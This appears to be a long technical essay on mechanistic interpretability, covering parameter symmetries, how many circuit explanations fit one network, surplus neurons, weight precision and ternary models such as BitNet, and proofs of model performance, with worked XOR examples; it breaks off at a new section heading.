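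In experiments on networks with random starting weights, hidden symmetries became more common with depth and rarer as width and input size grew together. Wide networks can still have more surplus parameters after training, because training can give them a function that a narrower network could also have computed. With random weights, a wide network generally computes a complicated function that uses most of its neurons.

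### What equivalent networks have in common

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how symmetries can change the activations of a network with one hidden layer. They treat each neuron's activity over a set of inputs as a feature. Any combination of symmetries changes these features only through some mixture of adding, duplicating and scaling them, and the reverse of each operation.

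For ReLU networks they also give a test of whether symmetries can turn one network into another. Group the neurons by the boundary at which they switch on and off. For each neuron, multiply the output weight by the length of its list of input weights and bias, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Then add up the results in each group. In the five-neuron XOR network, the totals are:

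g1 and g2: 0.4 × √2 + 0.2 × 3√2 = √2

h2: −2 × √3

k1 and k2: 5 × √2 − 5 × √2 = 0

The original h1 also has a total of √2, and h2 has not changed. Two networks are equivalent exactly when their totals match at every boundary and the linear parts of their functions also match. If a boundary's total is not zero, every equivalent network must have at least one neuron there. So XOR computed this way has two essential boundaries, however many neurons someone adds, and a total of zero identifies the boundary of k1 and k2 as accidental.

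This supports the view that surplus parameters only hide the structure, but a neuron at an essential boundary can still be active on either side of it. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a neuron that is active above the boundary can be replaced by one that is active below it, if other neurons supply the linear term z. A researcher would describe these two neurons in opposite terms.

The symmetries cause more trouble for people who compare activations than for people who analyse weights. Neuroscientists, for example, often compare a network with a brain using tables of similarities between responses to different inputs. They calculate the similarity for each pair of inputs as the dot product of the two lists of activations. In the two-neuron XOR network, the response to (0, 0) has a similarity of 0 with every other response, and no two different inputs have a similarity above 2. Adding two neurons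 that both compute ReLU(10 − 10·x1) and cancel each other in the output raises the similarity between (0, 0) and (0, 1) from 0 to 200 without changing the function.

Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible scores against a fixed reference table widens with every added neuron until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on which function the network computes. When the test inputs are images, and there are fewer images than pixels per image, networks that compute the same function can usually match any reference almost perfectly or be almost its exact opposite. For ten images, this takes at most 44 more neurons than the smallest equivalent network has.

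A rule for choosing among equivalent networks can remove this freedom. The simplest rule is to choose the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. That sum is 81.2 for the five-neuron XOR network and 10 for the two-neuron one. The minimum for any equivalent network is about 9.76, and reaching it requires a balance between each neuron's input weights and its output weight. At the minimum, cancelling neurons disappear, and each essential boundary affects the similarities in proportion to its total. Copies of a neuron may survive, but they no longer affect the similarity table. The table is then the same at every width if the layer has enough neurons to reach the minimum and the essential features pass a test of independence, which the XOR features do.

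Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so real networks may be closer to this ideal than an arbitrary network that computes the same function. But training balances the penalty against the loss, and the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their symmetries account for every pair of networks with the same function.

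Two networks can also solve the same task with different functions. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on XOR from random starting points, they found six kinds of solution in two families. All six give the right answers on the four XOR inputs, but the two families give different outputs between those inputs, and their similarity tables are almost unrelated. No rule about small weights within one group of equivalent networks can predict which family a training run will reach.

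Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that the best solutions of a highly overparameterised network usually form connected valleys. A straight line between two solutions crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path can keep the loss low. Symmetries create part of each valley, but along the rest the function may change even though the loss stays the same.

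Designers could avoid these ambiguities by using models in which each function has only one setting of the parameters, but this may have a cost. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare two small models:

logistic model: s(α + βx)

one-neuron network: γ + δ·s(α + βx)

Here s is a smooth step from 0 to 1. In the network, setting δ to 0 makes α and β irrelevant, so countless settings give the same constant function. The logistic model has no such ambiguity, but for some data in which x does help to predict the outcome, its best possible fit does not depend on x at all. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the same failure occurs in a broad class of smooth models that lack this ambiguity, and that the best-fitting neural network always captures at least part of any relationship. Gradient descent may not find that best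 fit, and the part captured may be very small. Still, the result suggests that some ambiguity comes with the flexibility that makes networks useful.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the second problem by holding a trained network's weights fixed and counting explanations. The network computed XOR and had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They accepted explanations made of logic gates, such as "x1 or x2, but not both", and tried two common strategies for finding them.

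One strategy finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every subset of the network's neurons and connections as its own network, and 85 of these subsets computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations and those of the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

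In the two-neuron network, the neuron h1 can be given two labels. Its activations for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If everything from 1 up counts as "on", h1 is an OR gate, but if only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. The second label fails in that network because h1 and h2 would then each have the same value for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different outputs. With more neurons, more labels remain possible. Part of the ambiguity also comes from restricting the labels to logic gates. "h1 counts how many inputs are on" is a single accurate description, but that restriction excludes it.

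The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. To test a candidate place, researchers run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is more demanding because it tests intermediate steps as well as answers. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 places that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

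They repeated the experiment with layers of two to five neurons, training on various logic gates. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The largest of these networks has only 51 parameters. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

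To see whether the problem persists in a bigger network, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers were 128 neurons wide, and its last three hidden layers had three neurons each. The narrow end alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

### How much the explanations disagree

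Counting circuits can overstate how much they differ. Of the 32 ways to keep or remove neurons in the five-neuron XOR network, six give the right answer for all four inputs if an output above 0.5 counts as 1. All six contain g2 and h2, the counter and the both-on detector. They differ only in whether they include g1 and whether they include k1, alone or with k2. Only the two circuits that include k1 without k2 are seriously misleading, because k1 then seems to contribute to the answer.

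Under a stricter test, which requires the outputs to equal those of the full network exactly, only two of the six circuits remain, one with the cancelling pair and one without. Parameter decomposition, which treats groups of weights as the parts, can remove even that difference, because the output weights 5 and −5 can form a single part that always contributes zero. Perhaps many of the 85 circuits would also merge under stricter tests, but Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even with the interchange test.

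They also trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates grew, up to four. Beyond four, the differences were no longer significant. A network that computes more functions has less room for alternatives, which suggests that language models might be less ambiguous than a tiny XOR network. However, Theiss and colleagues point out that developers enlarge their models as the tasks get harder, so the surplus need not shrink. Nobody has counted the explanations for a language model, because the number of possible circuits is far too large.

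Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one extra neuron. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or testing each explanation in several ways.

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute in interpretability over this point. Critics of one method warned that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, leading it to misdescribe how the network works. The method's defenders answered in part that people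 could still use its explanations to predict and steer the output.

Whether that answer is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. Changing one of a model's answers requires finding only one place where a change works, but confirming that the model no longer has an ability requires finding every mechanism that could produce it, including dormant ones. If a network contains two working copies of a mechanism, a complete explanation should list both, but the duplication doesn't show that the structure is undetermined. It is harder to settle cases where two algorithms fit the same neurons and pass the same interventions, and the XOR experiments show that such cases occur at least in tiny networks.

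### Surplus neurons in trained networks

Symmetries show what surplus could look like. To find out what training produces, Casper, Boix and colleagues (*Frivolous Units*, 2021) trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They measured two kinds of surplus. A network has many prunable units if removing a large number of its units at random leaves most of its predicted labels unchanged. A unit is redundant if its activity is nearly a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer.

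Prunable and redundant units are not the same thing. If we replace h1 with two copies whose output weights are 50 and −49, each copy is completely redundant, since the other has the same activity, but removing either one ruins the output. Conversely, a neuron with an output weight of zero is prunable even if nothing else in the layer resembles it.

In most of the experiments, the number of prunable units, redundant units or both grew faster than the network. In networks trained on ImageNet, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of prunable units by between 3.15 and 3.86 on average, and the number of redundant units by between 1.79 and 2.20. The number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant also grew, though more slowly, so wider networks used some of their extra capacity.

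The kind of surplus depended partly on the spread of the random starting weights. In versions of one classifier that did the same job, a small spread led mostly to prunable units, while a larger spread led to more redundant ones.

If surplus units were the main reason networks are hard to read, narrow networks should be easier to read than wide ones. Casper and colleagues generated images that strongly activate individual units in narrow and wide networks, and counted smoother images as more interpretable. Smoothness differed between the two, but neither width was consistently better. This is weak evidence because smoothness is a crude proxy for understanding, but it fits the finding that extra width makes weight-sparse transformers easier to read.

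Engineers had been removing surplus parameters for years before these measurements. They delete a trained network's smallest weights and often retrain the rest, which can shrink the network to a tenth of its size or less with little loss of accuracy. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis to explain this. They suggested that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to suit the task, and that a wider network does well because it contains more candidate subnetworks. To find such a subnetwork, they trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again.

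Pruning shows that much of a network is dispensable, but it helps less with decomposition. A pruned network can be as accurate as the original yet make different mistakes, which means it computes a different function. And if the original has millions of weights, even a tenth of them is too many for a person to read.

### When another part takes over

Redundancy also makes it misleading to ablate parts one at a time. In the five-neuron XOR network, removing k1 alone makes a useless neuron look essential. Removing g1 alone makes g1 seem not to matter, because the outputs become 0, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, which still round to the right answers. Yet the network fails when g1 and g2 are both removed.

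Language models can compensate more actively when components are removed. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the right name, but removing these heads did much less damage than expected because other heads, which had contributed little before, started copying the name instead. Judging the first group by the effect of its removal would therefore have badly underestimated its importance.

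In the same model, Balogh found that removing three groups of neurons together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This may have a similar cause. The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination, but a single block of GPT-2 Small has 4.7 million pairs of neurons and far more groups of three. Researchers therefore need a way to identify in advance which parts can stand in for each other.

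### Attempts to clear the surplus away

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to rewrite a network so that its surplus no longer shows. They began with a way to count the parameters that matter. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the parameter settings whose outputs differ from the network's by less than ε, measured as an average squared difference. Near the network's own setting, that difference usually grows with the square of a change in a parameter, so each parameter that matters has a permitted range proportional to √ε. With n such parameters, V is proportional to ε^(n/2). Making ε 100 times smaller makes V ten times smaller for each parameter that matters, while parameters with no effect don't change the rate. The effective parameter count is therefore

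N_eff(ε) = 2 × d log V / d log ε

The count depends on ε because a parameter with a tiny effect matters only when great precision is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest setting ε according to the question, for example at the typical difference between two training runs. They compare outputs rather than training losses because two networks can have the same average loss but compute different functions.

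They identify three sources of surplus. The first is dependence between the activations in a layer. In the XOR example, g2 is always three times g1, so raising the output weight of g1 by 0.3 and lowering that of g2 by 0.1 has no effect. In a layer that feeds 768 units, one such dependence leaves 768 weights free to vary. The second source, which can create a similar freedom, is later layers that respond to only some of the directions in which a layer's activations vary. The third is a group of ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. Within such a group, the layer acts like an ordinary weighted sum, so changes to the weights after it can cancel changes to the weights before it.

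Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned the first two sources into a practical method. It doesn't retrain the network, but describes each layer's activations along new directions. Starting at the last layer and working backwards, it takes these steps:

1. Record the activations on many inputs, and discard directions along which they hardly vary.
2. Measure how strongly each feature of the next layer responds to each remaining direction, and discard those with no influence.
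3. Rotate the remaining directions so that each one should interact with as few features of the next layer as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that ranks directions only by how much the activations vary along them. They first tested five small transformers trained on a well-understood task, adding two numbers modulo 113. Across the five models, PCA kept around 14 features in the middle layer that played no part in the computation, while the new method kept three. The new method's features interacted more sparsely than PCA's across the attention layer in all five models, but across the block of neurons in only three. The features were not clearly easier to interpret, and grouping them into modules worked only sometimes.

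The method did better on small, fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. About 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, a single direction carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas PCA spread it over several. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct label, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is decent evidence for their interpretation, because giving the network part of the answer this way should help only if it uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

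On GPT-2 Small, the method mostly failed. The four most important directions were interpretable and tracked a word's position in the text, but a random selection of the others made little sense. Deleting 80 to 95% of the interactions caused a relatively large increase in loss, and PCA allowed nearly as many deletions. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form does not suit large language models.

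One likely reason for the failure is that they deliberately assumed a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, no set of independent directions, perpendicular or not, can separate them all. Several of the same researchers later developed parameter decomposition, which allows more pieces than dimensions. The failure is therefore evidence against one way of removing the surplus, and it also suggests that surplus isn't the only thing that makes language models hard to interpret.

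Another approach compares several networks instead of cleaning up one. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2024), Flavio Martinelli, Berfin Şimşek, Wulfram Gerstner and Johanni Brea try to recover the weights of a target network from its outputs alone. They train several wider networks to imitate the target, then pool the imitators' neurons and group those with similar input weights. Neurons that the function requires should appear in every imitator, while surplus neurons should differ between imitators. The neurons that recur reveal those of the target, apart from their order and, depending on the activation function, their scale or sign.

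This procedure uses surplus neurons to find the structure. Extra neurons make it easier for an imitator network to learn the target's function, and comparing several imitators shows which neurons to discard. It works only if the imitators match the target almost exactly, because networks that have learned slightly different functions may not share the same neurons. Applying it to a language model would require training several models wider than the original to reproduce all its predictions almost exactly.

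## How much do the exact values of the weights matter?

Even a network with no surplus weights would have continuous ones, and a single continuous number can in principle hold any amount of information. If trained networks used this capacity, rounding or simplifying a weight would always lose information.

### A whole dataset in one number

Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) describes an equation by Steven Piantadosi, then at the University of Rochester, that can be made to fit any set of points by adjusting one number. Piantadosi's example was points in the shape of an elephant. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) explains how such equations work.

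Suppose the data are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary, with three digits each, these are 0.110, 0.010 and 0.101. Writing the digits one after another gives a single number:

α = 0.110010101 in binary = 0.791015625

The first three binary digits give back the first value. Multiplying by 8 moves all the digits three places to the left, and dropping the whole-number part discards the first value:

8 × 0.791015625 = 6.328125, which leaves 0.328125, or 0.010101 in binary

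8 × 0.328125 = 2.625, which leaves 0.625, or 0.101 in binary

The leading digits are now 010 and then 101, which are the second and third values. With τ binary digits per value, the same procedure recovers any list of numbers between 0 and 1 with an error below 1/2^τ. Boué also gives a smooth version, in which x is the position in the list:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

With suitable choices of α, this formula produces drawings of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures of cats and trucks. But α must be extremely precise. Storing 1,000 values with 8 binary digits each takes about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula also captures no patterns in the data, so its output after the last stored value is meaningless.

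The number of parameters therefore doesn't measure a model's complexity unless their precision is limited. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) uses a better measure, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-2 Small has about 2 billion bits. This is an upper limit on the information in the model, and training may use much less of that capacity.

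### How many bits a parameter holds

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much training data small transformers can store. They used random sequences, which no general rule can predict, so a model has to memorise them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so a token takes 11 bits to encode and a sequence takes 704. If using a trained model's predictions reduces a sequence to 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604.

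As the researchers added sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the size of the model, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Most of these models used 16-bit numbers. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit numbers, the average rose by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models stored almost nothing in the extra digits.

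Other estimates are similar or lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. All these figures are lower bounds, since networks might store more with better training. But they are so far below 16 bits that trained networks clearly do not work like Boué's formula.

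Rounding a finished network's weights to 4 bits can harm it even if its capacity is low. Training adjusts the weights to one another, so a particular weight may have to be accurate to several digits to work with the others. A different set of weights might do the same job with much coarser values.

### Language models with three values per weight

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 2 billion parameters that was trained to work with coarse weights, almost all of which are −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

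To round a matrix, the program divides every weight by the average absolute value in the matrix and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1, whichever is nearest. For example, the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.05 have an average absolute value of 0.4375. Dividing the weights by this average gives about 2.1, −1.6, 0.2 and −0.1, which become 1, −1, 0 and 0.

Ma and colleagues compared the model with full-precision models of similar size on 16 benchmarks. The table includes two of these benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (factual questions).

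| Model | Memory for weights | Average of 16 | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58, 2B | 0.4 GB | 54.19 | 58.38 | 33.57 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 2.6 GB | 55.23 | 56.79 | 38.37 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 3.2 GB | 48.70 | 45.11 | 45.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2 GB | 44.90 | 38.21 | 37.60 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 1.4 GB | 43.74 | 31.16 | 23.49 |
| MiniCPM, 2B | 4.8 GB | 42.05 | 4.40 | 34.13 |

BitNet's average score was within about one point of the best, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens and Qwen on 18 trillion. It had the top score on GSM8K, but on a second mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, it scored 43.4 to Qwen's 53.0. A ternary weight cannot hold 3.6 bits, and this limit on storage should affect answers to factual questions first. BitNet did worse on those than four of the other five models, but the models also had different training data, which could explain the difference.

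Networks other than language models also tolerate such coarse weights. In *When are 1.58 bits enough?*, Nielsen, Galke and Schneider-Kamp (2024) trained simple fully connected networks, networks for graph data and other kinds of transformer with ternary weights. These did about as well as their 16-bit or 32-bit counterparts, and sometimes better.

Rounding a network after training does more damage. When Ma and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5 1.5B to 4 bits per weight, its average on three benchmarks fell from 55.7 to 52.2 with one standard method and 51.2 with another. BitNet scored 55.0 on the same three. On a different set of eleven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 converted to ternary weights after ordinary training scored 49.8, while BitNet, a quarter of its size, scored 60.7.

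Much of the damage from rounding may come from a few weights. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) describes a method that rounds most of a trained model's weights to 2 or 3 bits but keeps the small fraction most important for a task at 16 bits. At this precision, models rounded by earlier methods often gave nearly random answers. The new method almost doubled the scores on GSM8K at 2 bits.

If trained networks had no short description, we would expect their performance to fall steadily as their weights became coarser. This is roughly what happens when the weights are made coarser after training. BitNet is evidence against the prediction, because a language model doesn't need finely graded weights if it is trained with coarse ones from the start. But BitNet's 2 billion ternary weights are still far too many to read, and it is tiny compared with the leading models of 2026.

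### How much a weight can move

The XOR network shows that a finished network can tolerate large changes in some weights. Its output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and outputs below 0.5 count as 0. The neuron h2 is active only for the input pair 1, 1, so its output weight, w, affects only the output for that pair. For that pair, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 + w, which has to be below 0.5. Any w below −1.5 therefore works, so −1.6 or −1,000 would do as well as −2.

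The slack in one weight depends on the others. If v is the output weight of h1, the network gives the right answers whenever

v > 0.5 and 2v + w < 0.5

When w is −2, v can be anything between 0.5 and 1.25, but when w is −1.6, the upper limit falls to 1.05. Rounding the weights together may therefore be harmful even if rounding any one of them alone is harmless.

Extra neurons can make up for coarse weights. Ternary weights can also express this network if it has one more neuron. The only weight outside the permitted range is −2, and two copies of h2, each with an output weight of −1, have the same effect.

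All this slack comes from the cut-off at 0.5. If another layer used the output's exact value instead, changing w from −2 to −1,000 would lower the signal for the pair 1, 1 from 0 to −998. Most neurons in a large network pass on their values without such a cut-off.

### Why errors stop in a digital circuit

Digital circuits apply a cut-off at every gate. For example, a gate that copies its input might turn any voltage above 0.7 into at least 0.95 and any voltage below 0.3 into at most 0.05, while the wire to the next gate can add or remove up to 0.2. A signal of 0.95 then arrives as at least 0.75, and the next gate raises it to at least 0.95 again. Errors don't build up, even over a million gates, because each gate removes the error before the next wire adds more.

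A chain of ReLU neurons with weights of 1 has no such protection. An active ReLU passes on any change in its input in full, so errors of up to 0.2 per step can add up to 1 after five steps. Weights larger than 1 make the errors grow faster. ReLUs do remove some errors, because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero even if its input is slightly off. Training may also find weights that keep errors small, but the network's design doesn't guarantee this.

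Signal restoration allows engineers to treat gates as modules. The table for an AND gate can leave out the exact voltages because the next gate's output doesn't depend on them. An engineer can therefore combine thousands of such tables and still predict the circuit's output exactly. A description of a neuron, such as "detects double quotation marks", also leaves out small variations, but the next layer still computes with them. Logic gate networks avoid this problem by using only 0 and 1.

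### Small errors in short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much these omitted details matter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no block of neurons, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers worked out how these models do it. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the head copies what it attends to. Given 5, 10, 39 and 40, for example, it should give about 77% of its attention to 40 and almost all the rest to 39, so its output is weighted towards 40.

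They then used this explanation to prove that each model reaches at least a certain accuracy. One way to prove this is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible, because a proof that relies on it doesn't have to check every case. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

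| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler lists, which settle the other cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The explanation made the proof tens of millions of times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 70%. With the crudest error estimates, some short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

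The guarantee is weak because of small errors with no apparent pattern. The largest rank-one piece of the matrix that sets the head's attention is about 620 times as large as the next, so approximating the matrix by this piece alone leaves only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and a shorter proof would replace each of those with a rank-one piece before multiplying them. Each replacement adds an error, and the proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

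In the real model, the errors mostly don't combine in the worst way. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no explanation for this shorter than multiplying out the matrices. Parameter decomposition has a similar problem with adversarial removals.

The explanation still describes how the models work on typical inputs, and proofs were tighter for models that matched it more closely. But a guarantee also has to cover everything an explanation leaves out, which makes the exact weights matter much more. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would be weaker but might remain useful for larger networks. Their models had one layer and no neurons, so errors had far fewer steps in which to build up than in a language model.

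### Turning continuous states into code

Sometimes a network's continuous values stand for whole numbers, and researchers can recover those exactly. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a program that does this automatically and writes out the network's algorithm in Python. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a short list of numbers that they update at each step. The procedure has four stages:

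1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. Use parameter symmetries to rewrite the network in a simpler form, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states on many inputs, and look for a regular pattern that allows each state to be replaced by bits or whole numbers.
4. List how these bits or numbers change at each step, and search for the simplest formula that fits.

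For example, suppose a hidden state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2. The network is evidently representing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the 1.5 and 0.2 are accidents of training.

In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS represented the clusters as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the digit to carry. It then generated a program that adds column by column and carries, a method engineers also use in digital circuits.

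The second stage matters too. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this stage wrote a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the five numbers and added them. The odd constants came from surplus freedom in the weights rather than from the task.

The networks performed all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS wrote a correct program for 32 of them. Some failures occurred because the hidden states were too noisy to sort into whole numbers without mistakes. In others, the network did not use whole numbers at all. One such task was to report which number had appeared most often so far, which a network can do by keeping a continuous running quantity instead of separate counts. MIPS also failed on some very simple tasks, including finding the largest number so far.

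These results support the idea that continuous values can hide discrete parts, but the tasks were chosen to suit the method, since they all involved bits or whole numbers. Much of what a language model represents has no obvious equivalent in bits or whole numbers. Even the small circuit that OpenAI's researchers found for counting brackets relies on a continuous average, a kind of computation that MIPS can't translate.

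### Why training stays continuous

Discrete networks may be easier to turn into code, but it is hard to train a network with discrete weights from the start. Gradient descent moves weights in tiny steps, and a weight limited to −1, 0 or 1 cannot change by such small amounts.

BitNet's developers get around this by keeping a 16-bit master copy of every weight during training, so the search is continuous even though the finished network is discrete. At each step, the program rounds the master weights, runs the network with the rounded values, calculates the adjustments as if there had been no rounding, and applies them to the master copy. A master weight can move gradually from 0.2 to 0.6 over many steps before its rounded value changes from 0 to 1.

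Doron-Arad (2024), in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*, shows why a direct search can be hard. Suppose a network's output is the sum of five weights and should equal 92. With continuous weights, we can set one weight to 92 and the others to 0. But if the first weight must be 0 or 14, and the others 0 or 23, 0 or 31, 0 or 47, and 0 or 58, we have to find a combination that works, in this case 14 + 31 + 47. Five weights allow only 32 combinations, but 60 weights allow more than a quintillion, and no known method is always fast when the permitted numbers are large.

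Doron-Arad proves that training with discrete weights can be this hard even with one training example, one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The same case is easy with continuous weights. The hardness proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. For deep networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1, a second result suggests that even checking a proposed solution can be impractical. That result depends on further unproved assumptions and on unusual neurons that multiply and divide.

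These results concern the worst case, in which training with continuous weights can also be hard. Doron-Arad notes that they have no direct implication for the rounding methods engineers use, and BitNet confirms that finding a good discrete network can be feasible. The worst-case results still help explain why developers search among continuous weights first.

### Whether coarser weights are easier to read

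Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, tested whether networks with discrete weights learn more readable algorithms for adding two numbers modulo 113. Ordinary transformers treat the numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles with trigonometric formulas. Li hoped that a network with weights limited to −1 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1, would learn something closer to whole-number arithmetic.

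It did not. Both kinds of network seemed to learn angle-based algorithms like those of full-precision networks. Their patterns were also noisier, especially with two values, which made the networks slightly harder to interpret. Li thinks this probably holds more generally, because gradient-based training steers discrete networks in much the same way as ordinary ones. The evidence comes from one toy task, and the networks were not fully discrete because their input and output layers still had continuous weights.

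Coarse weights are also unlikely to help much because they leave too many connections in place. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, BitNet's rounding rule sets about 31% of them to zero, so a neuron with 768 inputs would keep around 530 connections. OpenAI's sparsest models, by comparison, set about 99.9% of their weights to zero. Rounding also makes the remaining connections equally strong, so a researcher can no longer start with the strongest ones. Small whole-number weights do make it easier to compile a single neuron into a decision diagram, but that doesn't help with how neurons work together.

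Rounding the weights of a trained model does not seem to simplify it either. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit language models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The share of neurons that never became noticeably active hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.4% at both 16 and 4 bits. The number of neurons that contributed strongly to the answers rose in some models (from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 at 4 bits) and fell in others (from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits). Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change in either direction.

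Such totals can stay the same while individual features change. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, took a sparse autoencoder trained on the full-precision version of Gemma-2-2B and applied it to versions with rounded weights. Duan classed a feature as surviving if its activations in the full-precision and rounded versions had a correlation above 0.9, degraded if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower.

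| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

With its weights rounded to 6 bits, the model predicted text almost as well as before, but nearly half of its features were blurred. Features with weak peak activations were the most vulnerable, while strong ones usually survived. Deleting the smallest weights instead, with a similar effect on perplexity, harmed largely the same features. The features did not all fail at the same precision, so the experiment provides no natural cutoff between the digits that matter and those that don't.

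Duan used the simplest rounding method, and more careful ones should do less harm. The experiment tested whether features learned from the original model still fit the rounded one, so it doesn't show that the rounded model is harder to interpret. A new autoencoder trained on the rounded model might find features that are just as clear. But developers often release models in rounded form, so researchers who have explained the full-precision version need to check that their explanation still holds for the version people use.

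## Can a nonlinear neuron with many inputs be summarised?

Even with coarse weights, a neuron has hundreds of inputs, and their effects do not simply add. The neuron's formula is already short, but a useful summary must predict when the neuron will respond without listing its weights.

### When effects add and when they don't

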